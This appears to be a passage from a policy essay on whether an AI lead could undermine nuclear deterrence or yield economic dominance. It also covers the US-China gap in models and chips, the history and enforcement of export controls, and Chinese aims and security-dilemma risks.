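AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge data from sonar, sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and satellite radar to search for slight wakes on the surface. Underwater drones might patrol between the sensors. But the drones have limited range and endurance, covering even part of an ocean would take huge numbers of them, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters a rival controls. The rival could jam them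 or try to fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. China and Russia also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard them. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. AI could make submarines vulnerable again. In a thought experiment in a paper from OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond where it was expected to be when the class retired. The tenfold speed is an assumption, but the example shows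 how plans made decades ahead could fail if research accelerated, since a navy can't redesign its submarines every year.

China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks that move and hide. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) examines a scheme for tracking them with satellites that pass over roads every 24 minutes and drones that watch in between, and accepts that a robust version could weaken confidence in mobile missiles. But a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 24 kilometres between satellite passes, and the attacker would have to track every launcher and get the information in time to use it in a strike. Even a small chance that one weapon survives may be enough to deter an attack.

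If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A single tracking method that worked on every launcher would improve those odds, but then a single countermeasure could save many launchers at once. Missing a submarine would be even more dangerous, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

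The countermeasures are often simple. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on satellites. Large constellations of tracking satellites can survive the loss of individual satellites, but *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) estimates that a single nuclear explosion in space would immediately reach about 20% of the low-orbit band, and that its radiation can damage satellites for months or years. A state that used this defence would take an enormous risk and damage its own satellites too.

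Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, but they can be launched before an attack lands. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) considers a surprise attack by weapons that travel at low altitude and drop onto their targets late. Ground radar would confirm such an attack less than ten minutes before impact, compared with about twenty for an ordinary long-range missile. The defender might learn the exact targets only two minutes before impact. In the cases studied, the United States would still have time to launch a response, so the attacker couldn't count on preventing one. Other nuclear states have different warning systems. A state that must decide within minutes is also more likely to launch by mistake.

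### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

An attacker that can't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The legal publication Lawfare notes that nuclear weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but AI might help an attacker break into the systems that transmit launch orders. The attacker could still lose its own cities if the sabotage failed. The sabotage would have to work at the right moment, against backup systems the attacker may not know about, and without a full rehearsal. Lalwani describes the same problem as one of trust, asking whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

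AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that an attacker with working missile defences may not have to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike, because its interceptors could stop the missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still explode. A defence facing only the few missiles left after a first strike would do better, and robot factories could make interceptors plentiful. Building them would still take years unless the industrial explosion had already happened.

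Russia is developing the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could get past American defences by taking roundabout routes to avoid radar. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) finds little in the design that makes it harder to detect than an ordinary cruise missile. But it notes that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to collapse soon, even as American defences grow.

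This technical work is better evidence about the near future than about superintelligence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* disagrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, arguing that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection and that a state without comparable AI will eventually fail to improve its second strike fast enough. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the outcome, because most countermeasures work only if the defender has time to deploy them. A rival could also act before the leader was ready. The existing evidence therefore suggests that deterrence would survive a lead of months, but it does not settle what a long lead in superintelligence could do. Aschenbrenner may be right about such a lead, but his claim depends on technologies nobody has yet designed.

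### Growing faster than everyone else

A leader might instead become so rich that rivals could no longer compete. Sytsma's report for RAND models this possibility, which it calls a *decisive economic advantage*. In this scenario, the gap between a leading bloc and a following one is self-reinforcing, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and the hardware available to run it. Quality and wide use reinforce each other, and both raise income. The leader spends some of that income on chips and data centres, which allow still wider use.

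When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe the main loop:

- change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap
- change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap would widen by itself, or close if they are negative. β is how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how much better AI encourages use. When both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow if βρ is larger than λₓλ_z. For example, let both λ terms be −0.2 a year. If β and ρ are each 0.1, equal gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are each 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year. (The model measures the gaps in logarithms, so steady growth in them means that the ratio between the blocs rises faster and faster.)

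Scarce hardware slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead. If the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and it invested 10% of that income in hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. In one scenario, the leader had a twelve-month head start and investment responded quickly to profits. After twenty years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 56.6% of runs. In another 22.8%, the gap tended to widen but didn't reach that level, and in the remaining 20.6% the follower tended to catch up. These percentages are shares of the values Sytsma tried, so they don't measure how likely such a gap is.

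The results also depend heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. Sytsma drew its values evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed that a lead in AI quality would reinforce itself. Across all scenarios, those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the remaining runs reached that level. The model shows how economic dominance could happen without an intelligence explosion, but most of the cases counted as extreme involved one.

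The follower's chances also depend on whether AI progress reinforces itself. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then tried to restrict the leader's chips, investment and progress. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 11.5% of the cases with it. Even in the fast cases, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control. Sytsma leaves open whether such wealth would give the leader military or political control, and a nuclear-armed follower could still be dangerous even if it were very poor.

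Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a simpler route to dominance. Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth might speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets how much growth speeds up with size.

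If two economies start at 60 and 40 and do not trade, and k is 0.0005, the larger one initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years they reach 600 and 100, so the larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller to six times. Three years later it is about 51 times the size. As with the equations for software progress, the formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

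Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. It thinks the United States might reach that share after developing AGI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have it. The country or bloc would also have to do without some foreign goods for a while, since no country can make advanced chips alone.

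The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. American AI might design robots, but many of the factories and workers needed to build them are in other countries. If an American company's AI guided workers in a German factory, the robots would be in Germany. Competing companies would want to sell such services, and their government would have to stop them. Forethought therefore thinks that a country could not outgrow the world just by inventing AGI first. It thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort to keep the country's technology from spreading, most plausibly by a bloc that extended today's chip controls.

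### Ding's case for spreading the technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies over decades. Ding doubts that inventing first has ever mattered as much as people think. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals and much of science, but the United States became the leading economy. On Ding's account, it did so by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, with large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to install and run them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computing spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan fell back.

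On this view, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than how many firms can use a good model. Sytsma's equations allow for this because they multiply the quality of technology by the amount of effective labour, human and artificial, that works with it. A bloc whose technology is half as productive can therefore match the leader's output per person by using twice as much effective labour.

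Ding has only a few industrial revolutions to learn from, and AGI might not follow their pattern. In Ding's cases, the slow part was training enough people to adapt the technology to each business. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could do much of the adapting itself, and a company could copy a trained AI engineer as soon as it had chips to run it. Spreading the technology might then take years instead of decades. But the follower would get the same help from its own AI, even if that AI were several months behind. It would still fall further behind if it lacked the chips to run as many AI workers as the leader, or if its businesses were slower to change.

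## How large the American lead is and what maintains it

In late 2026 the best American AI models were probably six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead in chips was closer to four years, while China was well ahead in electricity. American policy focuses on chips, on the theory that a lead in models depends on them.

### Months behind on models

Dan Wang, who studies China at the Hoover Institution, puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Wang gives no method for this estimate, but other measurements are close. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. As of the start of 2026, the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. AISI's tests, which covered only hacking skills, found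 a lag of four to seven months.

In September 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported how DeepSeek's models and several American ones scored on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. It is hard to convert these scores into a lead in months, and DeepSeek has released stronger models since.

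Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. American companies keep some of their strongest models for themselves or for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the American lead could be larger than public tests suggest. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private, which would make China look further behind than it is. Anthropic estimates that the United States leads by "at least several months", but says such estimates are necessarily uncertain.

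### Chips and data centres

Compute is easier to count, partly because data centres are visible from space. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four were running, partly because one image showed vapour above a building and another showed blurred fan blades.

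Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company could have installed as each building opened, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 76% of the work of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts usually use as the unit of comparison. Horinger therefore has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 12% counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

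The gap in new production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), also for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's new flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences give Nvidia a lead in new compute of roughly 25 to 1, with Huawei producing about 4% of Nvidia's total. Anthropic cites an earlier analysis that also gave 4% for 2026, and 2% for 2027. The ratio depends somewhat on how one compares the chips. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as 2.5 H100s, and Somala and Bye count an Ascend 950 as half an H100, which would make the gap about 20 to 1.

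Huawei's main problem is manufacturing. Its partner SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because export controls block its access to the most advanced *lithography* machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce such machines itself before 2030. Huawei is compensating with larger chip packages, and it plans to wire 8,192 chips into a single system, where Nvidia links 72. But larger packages cost more and have more defects, and chips in a system that large can't all communicate at full speed. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't have stacked layers until 2030, while Nvidia's will reportedly have them in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind throughout.

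Estimates of each country's total compute show a smaller gap. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. These ratios are smaller than 25 partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use other domestic chips and American ones that they bought, rented or smuggled. Parrack argues that compute is a more important American advantage than a research lead of a few months, because chips can run AI systems that do the work of additional researchers and workers.

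Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If five American companies split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times the compute of a single Chinese project that used all of China's.

### Electricity, money, people and use

China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, according to Wang. It has 39 nuclear plants under construction, and the United States has none. On average, China has added more than Horinger's 286 megawatts every day, although much of the new capacity is solar and wind power that doesn't run around the clock. Electricity could limit American data centres long before it limits Chinese ones. But spare power only partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, because it lets Huawei run less efficient chips but can't increase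 the number that SMIC makes.

The United States has a large advantage in money. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that capital spending by five big technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. That would bring it to about $700 billion. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The American and Chinese figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is private spending and the second is public, but American companies also earn far more from AI and can reinvest that money.

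It is harder to say which country leads in talent. Wang thinks China has more researchers, but many of them move to America for higher pay, better access to compute and the company of other good researchers. The American lead in talent therefore depends partly on Chinese researchers continuing to come, and on the chips that help attract them.

Nobody has a good single measure of adoption. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, but this doesn't measure how much they use it. He also credits China with better coordinated efforts to put AI into its economy, especially in manufacturing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes that emphasis partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the constraints that developers face. In business software, the evidence points the other way. Anthropic,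 which sells a closed frontier model, reports that companies use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip problem. He has changed his mind over the past year. The compute gap keeps widening, and he now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He also points to China's weak economy and to entrepreneurs' fear of a state that humbled Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

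### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods that companies need a licence to export to certain countries. The main test for AI chips is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Another test, based on performance per square millimetre, covers small, dense chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

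Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of them. The *foreign direct product rule* applies American law to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, including the chips TSMC makes with American equipment. BIS also keeps an *Entity List* of organisations that need special permission to buy.

Equipment controls restrict American tools and services for factories making logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors, at what the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some of their own machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it has never delivered one to China. In December 2024 BIS revised both the chip and the equipment rules and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory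 that AI chips need. Anthropic wants governments to close the remaining gaps, which include older lithography machines and the servicing of machines already in China.

The government can review licence applications case by case or under a *presumption of denial*, which makes approval very unlikely. By switching between the two, it can change the policy a great deal without changing the technical thresholds. Enforcement relies heavily on sellers, who are supposed to check their customers and refuse a sale if they know the goods will end up at a forbidden destination. This works badly when a buyer uses a front company in a third country and the seller has little reason to look closely.

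### From the first rule to the H200

On October 7, 2022, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security released the first broad export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. At first, the chip rule applied only to processors that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and legally sold the modified versions, the A800 and H800, to China. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

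The October 2023 revision dropped the connection test, which ended sales of both chips, and extended licence requirements to more countries. BIS also added 13 entities, two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Factories abroad then needed a licence to make advanced chips for them. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was well under the limit. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it quite good at running finished models, though it was poor for training them.

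In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed even faster. In April it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

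In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) the next month caps a chip's sales to China and Macau at half its sales in the United States. Sellers must also show that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

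By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The figures come from a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in having better memory, so the approved chips were equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s. That is more compute than Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce in all of 2026, which is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s on Somala and Bye's figures.

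Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, with about as much compute as the whole Horinger site.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models in the region this way. In January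 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries after the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, stated that such purchases had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without one.

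The rental rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under its main test, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone in the world who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a combined total of more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. That limit leaves room for ordinary business use and small experiments but is far below the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under the limit by renting from many places at once.

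The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key issues for companies to raise in public comments. It also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

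BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although BIS normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". The rule came out in the week of Trump's planned visit to China (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

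By then Nvidia was in a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a company under investigation for possibly diverting restricted chips. Huang had resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of spying for China, and had then returned to the job. On December 3 he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He promised tighter compliance, described software that Nvidia uses to detect smuggling, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that, when questioned in person, he agreed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into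 China.

After the hearing, BIS could still license H200s for China, but Nvidia wasn't shipping any, and its most advanced chips remained off limits. The rental rule was in force, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. Senators of both parties wanted tighter restrictions. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to chip sales to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security. The committee had authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

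### Whether the controls work

The evidence that American export controls keep China short of compute is fairly strong. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at below 20%. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

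Anthropic collected that last quotation in a paper arguing for tighter controls, and executives who want to import chips have a reason to stress the shortage. But Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad, which it would be unlikely to do if it had chips to spare. Shilov (2026) reports, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that the company did so in September 2026 because it couldn't meet demand at home.

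Smuggling makes the shortage smaller than the rules intend. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales there in the third quarter of 2026. American officials and press reports also say that DeepSeek used banned chips to train its latest model as of May 2026. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central guess of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. The smuggling is evidence that enforcement is weak and that Chinese companies can't get enough chips any other way.

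Distillation lets developers get round the chip controls using fewer chips. Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own systems for producing training data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called it a "back door" on which they depend. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies would gain from a crackdown, and none of this evidence shows how many months distillation has saved Chinese developers. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, since a developer still needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively.

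Some critics argue that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek did train V3 cheaply, and export controls on chips can't block a better algorithm. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute. Both can be true, since a shortage may push engineers towards methods that need less compute while also slowing their search for further improvements.

The chip controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by keeping out their strongest competitor, and Huang has argued that American companies can counter Chinese rivals by competing abroad. However, Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the 2022 controls, and Beijing now presses companies to buy domestic chips. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, whether Nvidia can sell in China makes little difference to Huawei's sales. The promise of a protected market could still attract investment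 that pays off in the 2030s. For now, equipment controls matter more because they limit how many chips Huawei can make.

It is much harder to show that the controls have slowed China's models. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A developer with a ninth of the leader's compute would reach each level two years late, but the observed lag is well under a year. Methods may be improving faster than that, or Chinese developers may be putting a larger share of their chips into training. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips may also be narrowing the gap. Closing those routes could widen it a lot if they account for the short lag, but might do little if Chinese developers are catching up through better methods.

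It is hard to tell how much the chip controls have slowed China, because no one can observe how its developers would have done if they could have bought chips freely after 2022. Chinese models trailed American ones before the controls, and since then China has also had a weak economy, nervous entrepreneurs and a steady loss of researchers to America. Any of these could explain some of the lag. The rental rule may provide the closest thing to a test. If the companies that trained their models in Southeast Asia fall behind other Chinese developers in 2027, losing access to the chips there will be a likely reason, unless American companies have cut off distillation at the same time.

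## What China wants, and what a rival does when it falls behind

The American case for reaching AGI first assumes that China is also trying to. Advocates had little evidence for that assumption in 2024. They have more now, but China's companies and government seem to want different things.

### What China's leaders and companies say

The Chinese government's plans are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" initiative, which calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration in six broad areas, including science, industry and government, by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative has no equivalent target for how capable Chinese models should become. In April, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI development should focus on applications and that China had to become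 self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. In October, the party's proposals for the next five-year plan listed "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, among the industries the party wanted to grow.

Beijing has also shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". If it meant the latter, it was referring to systems like ChatGPT, released five months earlier.

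The People's Liberation Army calls its AI programme "intelligentization". China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese officers write about drone swarms, faster targeting and software that helps commanders decide. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, found that some officers expected combat to become too fast for people to follow. Most of these uses need specialised systems rather than AGI.

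Chinese companies are more direct about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu may have been speaking partly to investors, as American executives do. Still, RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes leading American and Chinese companies as "racing to achieve AGI", and that seems right for the companies.

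Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Chinese state is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see China talking or behaving that way, at least in public, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which would be odd for a government in an all-out race.

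### By choice, or for lack of chips

A country with a seventh or a ninth of its rival's compute would probably talk about adoption whatever its goals were, because adoption is where it can compete. Brookings attributes China's focus on adoption to both choice and constraint, but official documents alone can't show how much each contributes.

Beijing revealed more about its priorities in 2025, when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip and put the growth of its own chip industry first. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would probably have taken every chip it could get. But the H20 was poor for training, so turning it down did little to hold back China's work at the frontier. Chinese companies, meanwhile, went to Southeast Asia to rent the foreign chips they couldn't buy.

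China has also begun to guard its own technology. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

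The draft weakens the argument that China's lack of technology controls shows it isn't racing. Beijing evidently thinks some Chinese AI is worth keeping from others. But the exemptions protect the main ways Chinese models spread abroad, so the draft could also come from a government that wants commercial advantage and something to bargain with.

On the public evidence, leading Chinese companies want AGI, while the government wants a strong AI industry that doesn't depend on America. Nobody outside Beijing knows whether the government would back a crash programme if it had the chips, and it may not have decided. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to matter would need chips that China is short of. It is therefore partly true that a rival is pursuing AGI, but American advocates usually rely on the stronger claim that the Chinese state is set on using AGI to dominate the world,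 which remains unproven.

### How precautions look from the other side

China's aims could change in response to what America does. In a *security dilemma*, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart, since a data centre that serves chatbots can also be used to search for software flaws or design weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that outsiders can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles.

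American officials present chip controls as a precaution, but Chinese officials see them alongside a stated U.S. policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" and an official U.S. plan to "achieve global dominance". In an essay quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), Dario Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies and writes of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Many American readers think of 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but for a Chinese official it was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

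Pointing out that Amodei runs a private company may not help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Americans make the same inference about Chinese companies, with better legal grounds, since Chinese law requires companies to help the state.

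Rendall and colleagues warn that China, even if it isn't racing now, may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted. They also describe how an intense race could lead to a war that nobody planned. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Because AI power is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

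### Why a state might strike while it still can

A war could start even if both sides understood each other perfectly, because of what political scientists call a *commitment problem*. A state that expects to become much weaker would accept a fair settlement if it could rely on it, but its rival can't credibly promise to honour one once it is stronger. The declining state may then start a *preventive war*, a war to stop a threat from developing.

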